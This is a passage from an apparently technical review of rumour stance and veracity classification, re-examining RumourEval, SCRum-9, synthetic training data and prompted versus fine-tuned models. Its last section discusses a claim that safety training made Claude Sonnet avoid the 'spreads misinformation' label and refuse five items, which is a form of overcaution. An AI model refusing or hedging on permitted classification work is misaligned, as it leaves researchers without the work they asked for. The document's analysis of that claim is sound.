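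### Stance from a prompt

Shehata and colleagues gave the models RumourEval's definitions of the four labels, the opening tweet and one reply. They asked for a label, a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a short justification. The prompts contained no labelled examples. The researchers used the contest's development set to refine the wording and choose a temperature of 0.8, a fairly high value that makes answers vary from run to run.

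| System | Labels allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | four | 0.784 |
| Always "comment" | four | 0.741 |
| GPT-3.5 | four | 0.620 |
| GPT-4 | four | 0.580 |
| GPT-4 | support, deny, query | 0.774 |
| GPT-3.5 | support, deny, query | 0.650 |
| Always "query" | support, deny, query | 0.391 |

GPT-4's score of 0.774 can't be fairly compared with the contest entries' scores, because Shehata and colleagues removed every comment from the data before testing GPT-4. Their ranking of GPT-4 as third, after Turing and a team called ECNU, is therefore invalid. It also overlooks a team called UWaterloo, whose 0.780 would put GPT-4 fourth. The 2017 teams had to separate a small number of queries, supports and denials from 778 comments, which was the hard part of the task. Turing got only 62 of the 271 other tweets right, but comparing that figure with GPT-4's would be unfair to Turing, which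 could also answer "comment".

The three-label scores also seem to come from a smaller test than the paper's baseline does. They match 188 and 158 correct answers out of 243, the number of tweets left after removing the comments and the 28 opening tweets, but no whole number of correct answers out of 271. If the test had 243 tweets, always answering "query" would score 0.436 instead of 0.391, still far below GPT-4.

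GPT-4 was therefore fairly good at telling support, denial and queries apart when comments were ruled out, but it had trouble recognising comments. In the four-label test, it must have mislabelled at least 170 of them, even if it got every other kind of tweet wrong. Some of these errors are probably defensible. Derczynski and colleagues note that comments often express implicit support, and their crowd workers often disagreed about replies. In an example from Shehata and colleagues, a reply complains that the news on television is "so much different" from the tweet. The official label is "deny", and GPT-3.5, when allowed to give more than one label, answered "deny" with a confidence of 0.8 and "comment" with 0.2.

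The prompt also left out the tweets between the opening tweet and the reply. About 30% of the replies in the test set, 317 of 1,021, answer another reply rather than the opening tweet. Someone who saw only the Ardmouth rumour and "Exactly, people will believe anything" could easily take the reply as support. The organisers of the 2019 contest worried that human annotators might make a similar mistake, marking "absolutely!" as support when it agreed with a denial, and made them pass a 51-question quiz first. Branch-LSTM had access to the missing tweets, so the systems being compared differ in input as well as in method.

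### Why accuracy misleads here

Always answering "comment" gets high accuracy but doesn't show a journalist whether people are disputing a rumour. Scarton, Silva and Bontcheva (2020), in *Measuring What Counts*, proposed scores that penalise this, including wF2, and used them to re-rank the contest entries.

It starts with F2, a version of F1 that treats recall as more important than precision:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

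Missing a denial therefore lowers the score more than a false alarm does. wF2 then adds up the four F2 scores, using weights that reflect how useful each label is for checking a rumour:

wF2 = 0.40 F2(support) + 0.40 F2(deny) + 0.15 F2(query) + 0.05 F2(comment)

A program that always answers "comment" has a precision of 778/1,049 = 0.742 and a recall of 1 for comments, so its F2 for comments is (5 × 0.742 × 1) / (4 × 0.742 + 1) = 0.935. Its F2 for each of the other three labels is 0 because it never uses them. Its wF2 is therefore 0.05 × 0.935 = 0.047.

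The table gives the results for some of the 2017 entries.

| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | wF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 0.784 | 0.434 | 0.230 |
| UWaterloo | 0.780 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| ECNU | 0.778 | 0.467 | 0.263 |
| NileTMRG | 0.709 | 0.452 | 0.296 |
| Always "comment" | 0.742 | 0.213 | 0.047 |
| Always "support" | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.132 |

Turing drops from first place to seventh of eight. More than half of its wF2 comes from the support label, and so from the opening tweets. NileTMRG, which was less accurate than always giving the same label, moves up to first because it found more of the denials. ECNU still ranks first by macro-F1, although it recognised only about 1% of denials.

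wF2 has weaknesses too. Scarton and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and the ranking depends on them. When they tried the weights that one of the teams had used in training, which value queries above supports, a system that found only 6% of the supports came first. The score is also lenient towards false alarms. Always answering "support" is useless but earns almost three times the wF2 of always answering "comment". They recommend reporting several scores, which seems right.

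Shehata and colleagues reported only accuracy for stance, so readers can't calculate GPT-4's wF2, which could be much better than its accuracy suggests. A classifier that got 58% of the tweets with each label right and spread its errors evenly over the other three labels would match GPT-4's accuracy of 0.58, but its wF2 would be about 0.48, twice Turing's and well above that of any 2017 entry. GPT-4 may not have behaved like this, but its good score on the three-label test makes it plausible that it found many denials that Turing missed. The paper shows that GPT-4 was bad at recognising comments, but not that a fine-tuned classifier from 2017 would have been more useful to a fact-checker.

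### Judging whether the rumour is true

In the truth task, every 2017 team scored below the organisers' baseline of 0.571. NileTMRG was the joint best entry, at 0.536. In *NileTMRG at SemEval-2017 Task 8*, Enayet and El-Beltagy (2017) used a support vector machine that took as input the words of the opening tweet and the shares of replies that supported, denied or queried it.

Shehata and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only the opening tweet and tried three classification schemes. The two-way scheme allowed "true" or "false", and the three-way scheme added "unverified". In the two-step scheme, the model first decided whether a rumour was verified and, if so, whether it was true or false. They ran each scheme with zero, one and a few examples.

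| Scheme | Examples in prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | none | 0.679 | 0.714 |
| Two-way | one | 0.607 | 0.643 |
| Two-way | a few | 0.538 | 0.607 |
| Three-way | none | 0.643 | 0.393 |
| Three-way | one | 0.679 | 0.357 |
| Three-way | a few | 0.571 | 0.357 |
| Two-step | none | 0.429 | 0.357 |
| Two-step | one | 0.464 | 0.429 |
| Two-step | a few | 0.500 | 0.429 |

The paper highlights GPT-4's accuracy of 0.714, which it describes as a 25% improvement on the baseline. GPT-4 got 20 of 28 rumours right and the baseline got 16. With so few rumours, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's accuracy runs from about 0.53 to 0.85, which includes the baseline's 0.571. The 0.714 is also the best of 18 results on the same 28 rumours, and the best of many noisy results tends to overstate how good a method is.

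It is also hard to tell what GPT-4 got right. Eight of the 28 rumours are unverified, so a model that can only answer "true" or "false" can match the journalists on at most 20, which is GPT-4's total. GPT-4 may have been right about every rumour the journalists had settled.

The other reading depends on how the contest treated unverified rumours. Systems had to return a confidence of 0 for these, and the 2019 rules counted an unverified rumour as correct if the confidence was 0, whatever the label. The 2017 organisers probably did the same, since this would explain their baseline. Under that rule, answering "true" with a confidence of 0 every time would be correct for the 8 true and 8 unverified rumours, which is 16 of 28 or 0.571. Always answering "false" with a confidence of 0 would be correct for 12 + 8 = 20, or 0.714. So if GPT-4's score includes unverified rumours, it is no better than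 a constant answer could achieve.

The three-way results are easier to interpret because each rumour has one correct answer. *All-in-one* (2018), a study of trained systems, used this stricter scoring on the same 28 rumours. Always answering "true" scored 0.286, and the best trained model scored 0.571. If Shehata and colleagues scored their three-way answers equally strictly, GPT-3.5, which scored 0.679 when given one example, got three more rumours right than that model. GPT-4's three-way scores were all below 0.429, the score for always answering "false".

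### The models may have known how the stories ended

The rumours concern events from 2014 to 2016, years before the models' training text ended, so contamination is a serious risk. The training text could include later news reports about these events and the dataset's published labels.

Shehata and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run the contest's closed version, in which systems had no outside information, because the models had already been trained on so much text. Their three-way prompt even encourages the use of information from training, since it defines a true rumour as one that reliable sources confirm, "even beyond the tweet text". This is reasonable for checking old claims, but it gave GPT-4 an easier task than the 2017 teams had, since they were trying to predict an outcome without access to later reports.

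The test set makes this problem worse because many of its conversations are about the same rumours. Eight of the 28 are about Clinton's health or Marina Joyce's supposed kidnapping, so a model that has memorised how those two stories turned out could do well on more than a quarter of the test.

The trained systems also had an advantage, since 20 of the 28 test conversations concern events from their training data. *All-in-one* also reports a harder test on the PHEME rumours, in which the model judged rumours about an event missing from its training data. Across the five largest events, the best model had an accuracy of 0.492, slightly below the 0.511 for always answering "true", though its macro-F1 was higher, at 0.396 against 0.226. The task is also difficult for people who haven't done the reporting, as a non-journalist on the research team who labelled these rumours by hand matched the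 journalists only 60–65% of the time.

Contamination is less of a concern for stance, because a reply's label depends on what its writer meant. Knowing whether Clinton had pneumonia doesn't help a model recognise a sarcastic denial. A model could still have memorised the published stance labels, but GPT-4's accuracy of 0.580 makes that unlikely.

To test whether a prompted model can judge rumours as they spread, researchers would need to use rumours that started after the model's training text ended and stop it from searching for later reports.

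### Two steps and a confidence score

The two-step scheme gave some of the worst results in the experiment, although it should have helped with unverified rumours. Both models classified most rumours as unverified at the first step, including many that journalists had shown to be false, and the second step could not correct these errors.

The wording may be part of the reason. In ordinary English, a "verified" rumour is one that turned out to be true, so a model could sensibly call a debunked rumour "unverified". In the scheme, however, "verified" covers both true and false rumours. A first question such as "Has a reliable source settled this?" might have worked better. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 with every version of the two-step prompt and much worse on the three-way scheme, which suggests that it was more likely to avoid a definite answer when the prompt allowed it. This caution could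 be useful in a newsroom, even though it lowers the score.

The researchers also report how well the models' stated confidence matched their results, using the root mean square error (RMSE), where lower is better. GPT-4 scored 0.178 and the best 2017 team scored 0.672. According to the paper, a wrong answer counts as an error of 1. GPT-4 was wrong on 8 of 28 rumours, so its RMSE should be at least √(8/28) = 0.53, even if it was perfectly confident in every correct answer. The published figure must therefore follow a different rule. Two of the 2017 teams also have figures slightly below the minimum under the stated rule, so the contest's scoring program may have treated unverified rumours more leniently. Until someone recalculates the figures, the 0.178 isn't good evidence that GPT-4's stated confidence reflects how likely it is to be right.

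### Later results with trained systems

The 2019 contest attracted 22 entries. *RumourEval 2019* (Gorrell, Kochkina and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test set of 56 Twitter rumours about natural disasters and 25 rumours from Reddit, where conversations are longer and 88% of posts are comments. Gorrell and colleagues ranked the stance entries by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The table also gives the wF2 that Scarton and colleagues calculated a year later.

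| System, 2019 test | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | wF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLCU NLP | 0.841 | 0.619 | 0.500 |
| BUT-FIT | 0.852 | 0.607 | 0.441 |
| eventAI | 0.735 | 0.578 | 0.602 |
| Always "comment" | 0.808 | 0.223 | 0.048 |

BLCU NLP fine-tuned OpenAI's original GPT model on whole chains of posts and added training data from other public collections. BUT-FIT combined several fine-tuned BERT models. Both beat the organisers' version of branch-LSTM, which had a macro-F1 of 0.493. eventAI had the highest wF2, although its accuracy was lower than that of always giving the same answer. It also won the truth task, with a macro-F1 of 0.577, against 0.286 for the next entry submitted on time.

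These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's, because the 2019 test has different rumours and a different mix of labels. But they show that fine-tuned language models recognised many of the supports and denials that the 2017 winner missed, so Turing's 0.784 is a poor measure of what fine-tuning can achieve.

Khandelwal (2021), in *Fine-Tune Longformer for Jointly Predicting Rumor Stance and Veracity*, trained Longformer on both tasks at once. The model received each whole conversation in chronological order so that it could relate each post to its neighbours. It outperformed the earlier systems on both tasks in the 2019 data. On the 2017 truth task, GATE Cloud's *Rumour veracity classifier*, a trained system that gives more weight to words typical of rumours, was just over 60% accurate, classifying at least 17 of the 28 rumours correctly.

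GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their scores from April 2024 are a poor guide to how well current models could classify the same replies. A fairer test would give a current model the whole conversation branch above each reply, keep all four labels, and report recall for denials as well as accuracy.

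## Rumour stance in nine languages, and training data written by language models

The RumourEval replies are in English. Li, Vasilakes and colleagues (2026) collected replies in nine languages for *SCRum-9*, with far more supporting and denying replies, and used them to compare prompted models with fine-tuned encoders. The prompted models usually did better, unlike in most of the comparisons so far. The main reason seems to be that the encoders had been trained on English tweets about other rumours. With new training replies written by language models in all nine languages, the encoders did much better and overtook several of the prompted models.

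### The replies and their labels

SCRum-9 contains 7,516 replies to posts on X in Czech, English, French, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The posts repeat 2,156 claims from fact-checking sites, on subjects such as COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and US elections. Li and colleagues took only direct replies to each post, so a model doesn't need the rest of the conversation to interpret them. About 35% of the replies are comments, compared with 74% in the 2017 RumourEval test. Another 35% deny the post, 26% support it and 5% query it.

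Native speakers labelled the replies after 40 minutes of training and a trial on 60 English examples. Two people labelled each reply, and a third labelled it if they disagreed. The most common label became the official one, with ties settled at random. Annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and if they chose 3 or below, they had to give a second-choice label or say they were highly uncertain. The guidelines count sarcastic support as denial and don't count rhetorical questions as queries.

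Annotators can easily disagree when applying these rules. If someone answers the Ardmouth post with "Lovely, so that's what I've been giving my kids", one annotator might call it support because the writer seems to believe the rumour, while another might call it a comment because the writer doesn't say so.

### The best score a system could reach

Two annotators chose the same first label 55% of the time on average, from 40% in German to 62% in French. They disagreed most often over whether to label a reply "support" or "comment". Annotators whose first choice was "support" or "denial" usually picked "comment" as their second.

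A system could score above 55%, because agreement between annotators is not a strict limit. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who applied the same rule but made random errors, and trained a model on their labels. The annotators' average F1 against each other was 0.58, while the model's average against them was 0.67. Random errors partly cancel out in training, so the model learns the more likely label for each item and gives it every time.

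A rough calculation gives a better estimate of the limit. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, treat an expert as a biased coin that lands on the majority label with probability p, so the expert's expected accuracy is p. Suppose each SCRum-9 annotator picks the most popular label with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Two annotators then agree with probability

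p² + (1 − p)² / 3

which equals 0.55 when p is about 0.72. Another trained annotator would therefore match the most popular label about 72% of the time. A system that always gave the most popular label would still miss some official labels, because these come from only two or three people. Under the same assumptions, it would match about 85% of them. If annotators hesitate between just two labels for each reply, such as support and comment, p falls to 0.66 and the limit to about 73%. Real replies vary in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide. They also apply to accuracy, not to wF2, the weighted score that Li and colleagues report, although the same noise lowers the best possible wF2.

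Disagreement among annotators also makes weak and strong systems harder to tell apart. Elangovan and colleagues compared radiologists with AI models on chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. The radiologists had an F1 of 0.98 for detecting medical devices on X-rays where the five agreed, and the models were more than 20 points behind. The radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72 where the five had split three to two, and the models were slightly ahead. The researchers recommend reporting scores separately by level of agreement. This is possible for SCRum-9 because Li and colleagues released every annotator's labels.

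The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes a shift from treating disagreement mainly as noise to modelling it as information about how people interpret a text. In line with this shift, Li and colleagues rescored every system, accepting either the first-choice or the second-choice label. The wF2 of Gemma, the best model, rose from 0.57 to 0.68 in English. They conclude that many of the models' apparent errors reflect human uncertainty. Some probably do, but accepting two answers would raise the score even for random guessing. The second choice is usually "comment", so a model that falls back on "comment" when unsure gains a lot from this rule.

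### Prompted models against an encoder trained on English

Li and colleagues prompted five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual encoder that Maggini and colleagues used, on the 6,702 tweets in the RumourEval 2019 training set. The table shows wF2 averaged over the nine languages.

| Model | No examples | Four English examples |
|---|---|---|
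| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned on English tweets | 0.28 | |

Without examples, Gemma scored between 0.48 in Hindi and 0.59 in Spanish, and it beat XLM-RoBERTa in every language. Llama and Qwen were only level with XLM-RoBERTa on average, but both beat it in all nine languages once the prompt included four labelled examples, one for each stance.

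Always answering "deny" would score about 0.29, because denials are common in SCRum-9. XLM-RoBERTa, and Llama and Qwen without examples, therefore did no better than that.

These results don't show that prompting beats fine-tuning for stance in general, because XLM-RoBERTa wasn't trained on any labelled replies from SCRum-9. It scored 0.48 on the RumourEval 2019 test, 0.34 on the English part of SCRum-9 and an average of 0.27 on the other eight languages. About two-thirds of the total drop was therefore already present in English. The English part differs from RumourEval in its rumours and mix of labels, and a classifier trained mostly on comments will tend to answer "comment" too often. In most earlier comparisons where fine-tuning won, the training and test items came from the same collection.

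Translating the training tweets into the other eight languages lowered XLM-RoBERTa's average score from 0.28 to 0.22, and even its English score fell from 0.34 to 0.25. The translated tweets cover no new rumours, and comments are still overrepresented among them.

The four examples in the prompts came from the same English training set, yet they helped. One likely reason is that they represented the stances equally, so the models had no reason to expect mostly comments. The models also had written definitions of the four labels.

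Translating the test posts into English with Google Translate helped more. With no examples in the prompt, it raised Qwen's average score over the eight other languages from 0.27 to 0.32 and Gemma's from 0.53 to 0.57. The gains were smaller for Llama and DeepSeek, and DeepSeek did worse on translated Spanish, French and Portuguese. Li and colleagues also tried leaving the posts in the original language and adding four unlabelled English tweets with their translations to the prompt. This raised Gemma's average to 0.61, slightly above its score with four labelled English examples, but cut Llama's from 0.28 to 0.16.

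### Replies written to order

An organisation that wants a small, cheap classifier in nine languages rarely has labelled replies in all of them. Li and colleagues tried having language models write the replies. They took ten rumour posts per language from SCRum-9, asked each model for ten replies to each post in each of the four stances, and used the requested stance as the label. Given the Ardmouth post and a request for denials, a model might write "Rubbish, the water company tested it this morning". Each model wrote 3,600 replies, 400 per language, or slightly fewer if it refused to write some replies to misinformation.

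They used each model's replies to fine-tune XLM-RoBERTa and XLM-T, a version of XLM-RoBERTa with extra pretraining on tweets. The table again shows wF2 averaged over the nine languages.

| Source of the training replies | XLM-RoBERTa | XLM-T |
|---|---|---|
| Real English tweets (6,702) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gemma | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Mistral | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Llama | 0.40 | 0.43 |
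| Qwen | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Every set of about 3,600 synthetic replies was better training data, on average, than the 6,702 real tweets. The most striking case is German, where Qwen scored 0.21 when prompted without examples and XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.43 after training on Qwen's replies. A model can evidently write a clear denial even if it often fails to recognise one. Part of the German gap comes from prompting without examples, though, since Qwen scored 0.38 when given four.

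The synthetic replies had several advantages over the English tweets. They covered all nine languages and contained equal numbers of each stance, which suits wF2. They also answered posts from SCRum-9 itself, so if the real replies to those posts stayed in the test, XLM-RoBERTa had already trained on the posts. This would not have revealed the labels, because each post came with all four stances, but it would have helped with vocabulary and subject matter. The effect was probably small. Ten posts are more than half of the 19 in the Russian part, yet Russian was one of the languages where synthetic training worked worst. Training on an equal number of real English tweets for each stance would show how much of the gain comes from balance alone.

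Training encoders on synthetic replies failed in some cases. Without examples in its prompt, Gemma averaged 0.53 and outperformed both encoders trained on its replies. In Russian, XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.31 with replies from Qwen or Gemma, slightly less than with the English tweets (0.32), and XLM-T fell from 0.35 with the tweets to 0.23 with Mistral's replies. Adding four examples to the prompt often worked as well as training an encoder. With them, Mistral beat both encoders trained on its replies, and DeepSeek was the only model that XLM-RoBERTa still clearly beat. Native speakers did not check whether the synthetic replies expressed the requested stance or sounded natural.

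In an earlier preprint of *SCRum-9*, Li, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025) trained XLM-RoBERTa on a mixture of synthetic and unlabelled real replies, using a form of self-training, in which a model learns partly from labels it has assigned itself. They reported that the model beat large prompted models on both SCRum-9 and RumourEval 2019. The published version leaves this method out.

Researchers have found similar benefits on other tasks. *The Power of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data for Stance Detection (2024)* reports that a BERT model trained on 1,000 synthetic examples about a political question did almost as well as one trained on real labelled data. Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, had Llama 3 70B write examples in 11 languages for tasks such as sorting texts by topic. XLM-RoBERTa trained on these examples beat Llama itself by an average of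 13 points in languages with few resources, such as Welsh and Telugu, and by 5 to 6 points in English and German.

Llama had an advantage when generating training data, however, because its prompt included ten human-labelled examples for that task and none for classification. On sentiment, a task that is common in language models' training data, XLM-RoBERTa never outperformed Llama. Pecher and colleagues also found that synthetic examples matched human-labelled ones only when there were few of either. As the numbers grew, the synthetic examples added less because they were less varied.

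### Learning stance from labels for truth

Another way around the shortage of stance labels is to use labels for whether a rumour is true, which take less work to collect because each one covers a whole conversation. False rumours tend to attract more denials, so a truth label gives some evidence of the stances in the replies.

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Tuning for Detecting Stances and Debunking Rumors Jointly*, built a system called JSDRV on this idea. It has one copy of Llama 2 7B for stance and another for truth, plus a small network called the selector. People supply truth labels for half of the training claims and no stance labels for the replies. Training works as follows:

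1. The stance model trains on a general political stance dataset, and the truth model on the claims that people have labelled.
2. The system draws a claim, labelled or unlabelled, and a sample of its replies. The stance model gives each reply a label and a short explanation.
3. The selector decides which replies to keep. The truth model then judges the claim from the kept replies, and the selector decides whether to keep the claim too.
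4. The selector receives a reward. For a labelled claim, the reward depends on whether the truth model's verdict matches the human one. For an unlabelled claim, it depends on whether the mix of stances resembles the mix under labelled claims with the same verdict.
5. Both Llama models train on the items the selector kept, and the cycle repeats.

The reward is described as the sign of the cosine similarity between two probability distributions. Probabilities are never negative, so their cosine similarity can't be negative. The reward would therefore almost always be 1, and the selector would learn very little from it. The code probably works differently, because removing the stance selector lowered the stance score from 0.605 to 0.571.

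A year later, much of the same team published a different approach in *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Multiple-instance learning is a method for training on labelled groups when the items inside them have no labels. Here, each group is a claim with its replies. The system trains a yes-or-no classifier for each of the 16 pairs formed by four truth labels (true, false, unverified and not a rumour) and four stances.

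The "false and deny" classifier, for example, estimates the probability that each reply is a denial. It then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the replies that matter most, to estimate the probability that the claim is false. Training corrects only this final probability. The system then combines the 16 classifiers using learned weights. A reply's score for "deny" is the weighted sum from the four classifiers that target denial, and a claim's score for "false" is the weighted sum from the four that target falsehood.

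ChatGPT writes explanations, which a BERT model turns into numbers and adds to the representation of each reply. For instance, ChatGPT is asked what the characteristics of the "support stance" are in a given reply. The question assumes the reply shows support, so ChatGPT may invent signs of support where there are none. It is also unclear how the system tells the stances apart, since the four classifiers that target "false" all train on the same claim labels.

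The table gives macro-F1 on a Twitter test set with 297 rumours and 100 claims that are not rumours.

| System | Stance | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 0.505 | 0.465 |
| JSDRV with BERT in place of Llama | 0.565 | 0.780 |
| JSDRV | 0.605 | 0.804 |
| Multiple-instance learning with ChatGPT explanations | 0.600 | 0.802 |

The two trained systems performed almost equally, and both did much better than prompting, especially at judging truth. On stance, JSDRV also beat JointCL, a classifier trained with real stance labels but on only a small held-out part of the test data. JSDRV, trained on the same part without its stance labels, scored 0.550, compared with 0.505 for JointCL. Systems trained on thousands of stance labels would be a harder test.

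The test set has 297 rumours, the same number as the training set of RumourEval 2017, which covers many of the same news events as PHEME. Both systems did best on stance when they trained on truth labels from PHEME, so they may have already learned the verdicts on some of the test rumours. The effect is probably limited, since JSDRV still scored 0.786 on truth after training on other Twitter collections.

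The approach also depends on how strongly stance and truth are linked. In the Twitter test data, denials made up about 12% of replies to false rumours and 6% of replies to true ones, compared with 17% and 7% on Weibo. The difference is useful across a long conversation, but a true rumour that people find hard to believe would also attract many denials, and systems trained this way would be more likely to classify it as false.

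## Newer commercial models against RoBERTa on Reddit comments

The stance experiments so far used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or small open models for prompting. In April 2026, Lee and colleagues tested newer commercial models on 900 Reddit comments about three debunked claims. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini Flash Lite 2.5. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on comments about the same claims, had a macro-F1 of 0.62, and the best prompted model had 0.50.

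The researchers concluded that a small fine-tuned model is still more reliable. That is probably right for someone who already has labelled comments about the claim, but their results also suggest that much of the gap came from the wording of the labels in the prompt. With labels written for each claim, Sonnet's average rose from 0.42 to 0.57.

### Three claims and 900 comments

| Claim | PolitiFact rating | What is wrong with it |
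|---|---|---|
| A billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California | False | They own most of a large water bank, which holds a small fraction of the state's supply |
| Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach to cure COVID-19 | Mostly False | He speculated at a briefing about using disinfectant inside the body, but told nobody to do it |
| Tattoos on Kilmar Ábrego García's knuckles prove that he belongs to the MS-13 gang | Pants on Fire | Someone added the letters "MS13" to the photo digitally |

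Lee and colleagues collected 65,173 comments from 62 threads and had GPT-4o suggest examples of "belief", "fact-check" and "other". A human annotator accepted or rejected the suggestions, which produced 100 comments of each kind for each claim. In each round of testing, the researchers trained RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT on 240 labelled comments per claim.

Six of the seven prompted models generate text: the three commercial ones and Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their prompt lists three labels, "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary". It leaves out the claim, definitions of the labels and the rest of the thread. The annotators didn't see the thread either, but they had a description of each class for each claim.

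The seventh, BART-MNLI, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers put each label into the sentence "This text is about …" and chose the label whose sentence the model rated most likely to follow from the comment.

### Scores by class

The table gives F1 for each class and macro-F1 over all three.

| Model | Belief | Fact-check | Other | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
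| BART-MNLI | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

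With three classes of equal size, random guessing scores about 0.33 in every column. BART-MNLI did no better, although Lee and colleagues call it a surprisingly strong baseline. One likely reason is that the sentence built from the first label reads "This text is about spreads misinformation", which is ungrammatical and describes a topic rather than an attitude. Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026) had similar trouble in *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, where three stance classifiers of this type put every comment into the same class.

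Fine-tuning helped most with belief, where RoBERTa scored 18 points higher than Haiku, but its F1 of 0.52 is still low. A program that labelled every comment "belief" would get an F1 of 0.50 for that class, since it would find all 300 belief comments and be right a third of the time. It would score zero on the other two classes, so RoBERTa is much better overall.

Sonnet's score of 0.17 means it found only about 30 of the 300 belief comments, assuming at least half of its belief labels were correct.

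### What counts as belief

The phrase "spreads misinformation" describes the belief class poorly for the bleach claim, as it does for the water claim. For the bleach claim, the class includes anger, ridicule and political humour. Someone who writes "Bottoms up, doctor's orders" under a post about bleach is mocking Trump and may know exactly what he said at the briefing. The annotation guide counts ridicule as belief, but the paper also lists "humour or satire" as a typical feature of "other". A person given only the three label names would often disagree with the annotators.

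The bleach claim is also a problem because it is only partly false. A comment saying that Trump talked about putting disinfectant into people's bodies is close to what happened, so there is some reason for a well-informed model not to label it misinformation.

Leaving the claim out of the prompt probably makes this worse. Suppose someone answers the Ardmouth post with "They've known for years and said nothing." A reader who has seen the rumour can tell that this person believes it. A model whose prompt never mentions the reservoir could reasonably label the reply "neutral or unrelated commentary".

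*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), which covers cancer misinformation on Reddit, words the label more directly. Its prompt defines "accepts" as endorsing, believing, supporting or promoting the claim, and tells the model to focus on the writer's stance towards the misinformation itself.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) gives three reasons why a model's label may differ from the official one. The model may fail to apply a clear rule, the written rules may not cover the case, or the official label may be doubtful. The prompted models in this test never received the rules, so their errors are weak evidence that they can't recognise belief.

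### Labels written for each claim

Lee and colleagues also tried six labels for each claim, based on their reading of the annotated comments. For the water claim these were "outrage", "endorse", "fact-check", "scepticism", "meta" and "off-topic". A program converted the answers back to the three classes. The table gives macro-F1 for each claim.

| Model and labels | Water | Bleach | Tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|
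| Haiku, generic | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Haiku, claim-specific | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemini, generic | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Gemini, claim-specific | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet, generic | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Sonnet, claim-specific | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

With the new labels, Sonnet went from the worst of the three commercial models to the best on every claim. Its average of 0.57 is five points below RoBERTa's. The headline figure of 0.50 for the best prompted model comes only from the test with generic labels.

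Sonnet also closes the gap with RoBERTa on belief, with an average F1 of 0.55 (0.72 on the water claim, 0.46 on bleach and 0.47 on tattoos) against RoBERTa's 0.52. RoBERTa's remaining advantage is mostly on "other", where Sonnet averaged 0.51. This weakens the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning matters most for detecting belief.

The claim-specific labels didn't help every model. Haiku's average fell slightly, and Llama 3 70B's belief score on the water claim was only 0.09. Prompting with these labels also isn't truly zero-shot, because the researchers wrote them after reading the test comments. A newsroom with a new claim would have to read a sample of comments before writing its own labels.

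It is also unclear how the program converted the six labels into three classes. The lists appear to have two labels for each class, but the text puts "scepticism" and "photoshop" under "other". Under the annotation guide, though, a comment saying the tattoo photo is fake counts as a fact-check. If the program used the mapping in the text, a model that correctly answered "photoshop" got no credit. For the bleach claim, the first label is "disbelief", but its place in the list suggests it stands for belief. This mismatch might explain why the new labels helped so little for that claim.

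### Did safety training cause Sonnet's failure?

Lee and colleagues attribute Sonnet's low belief score to safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers. They argue that this training makes Sonnet less likely to label a comment as spreading misinformation, and they cite its refusals as evidence.

The refusals can't explain the score, because there were only five and an older model answered those. Even if all five had been belief comments and Sonnet had labelled them all correctly, its F1 for belief would have risen only from 0.17 to about 0.20.

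Safety training might still have affected the other 895 answers. "Spreads misinformation" is an accusation, and a model trained to be careful about accusations might use the label sparingly. Sonnet's much better results with labels such as "outrage" fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with the simpler one that Sonnet took "spreads misinformation" literally and didn't apply it to people who were angry or joking.

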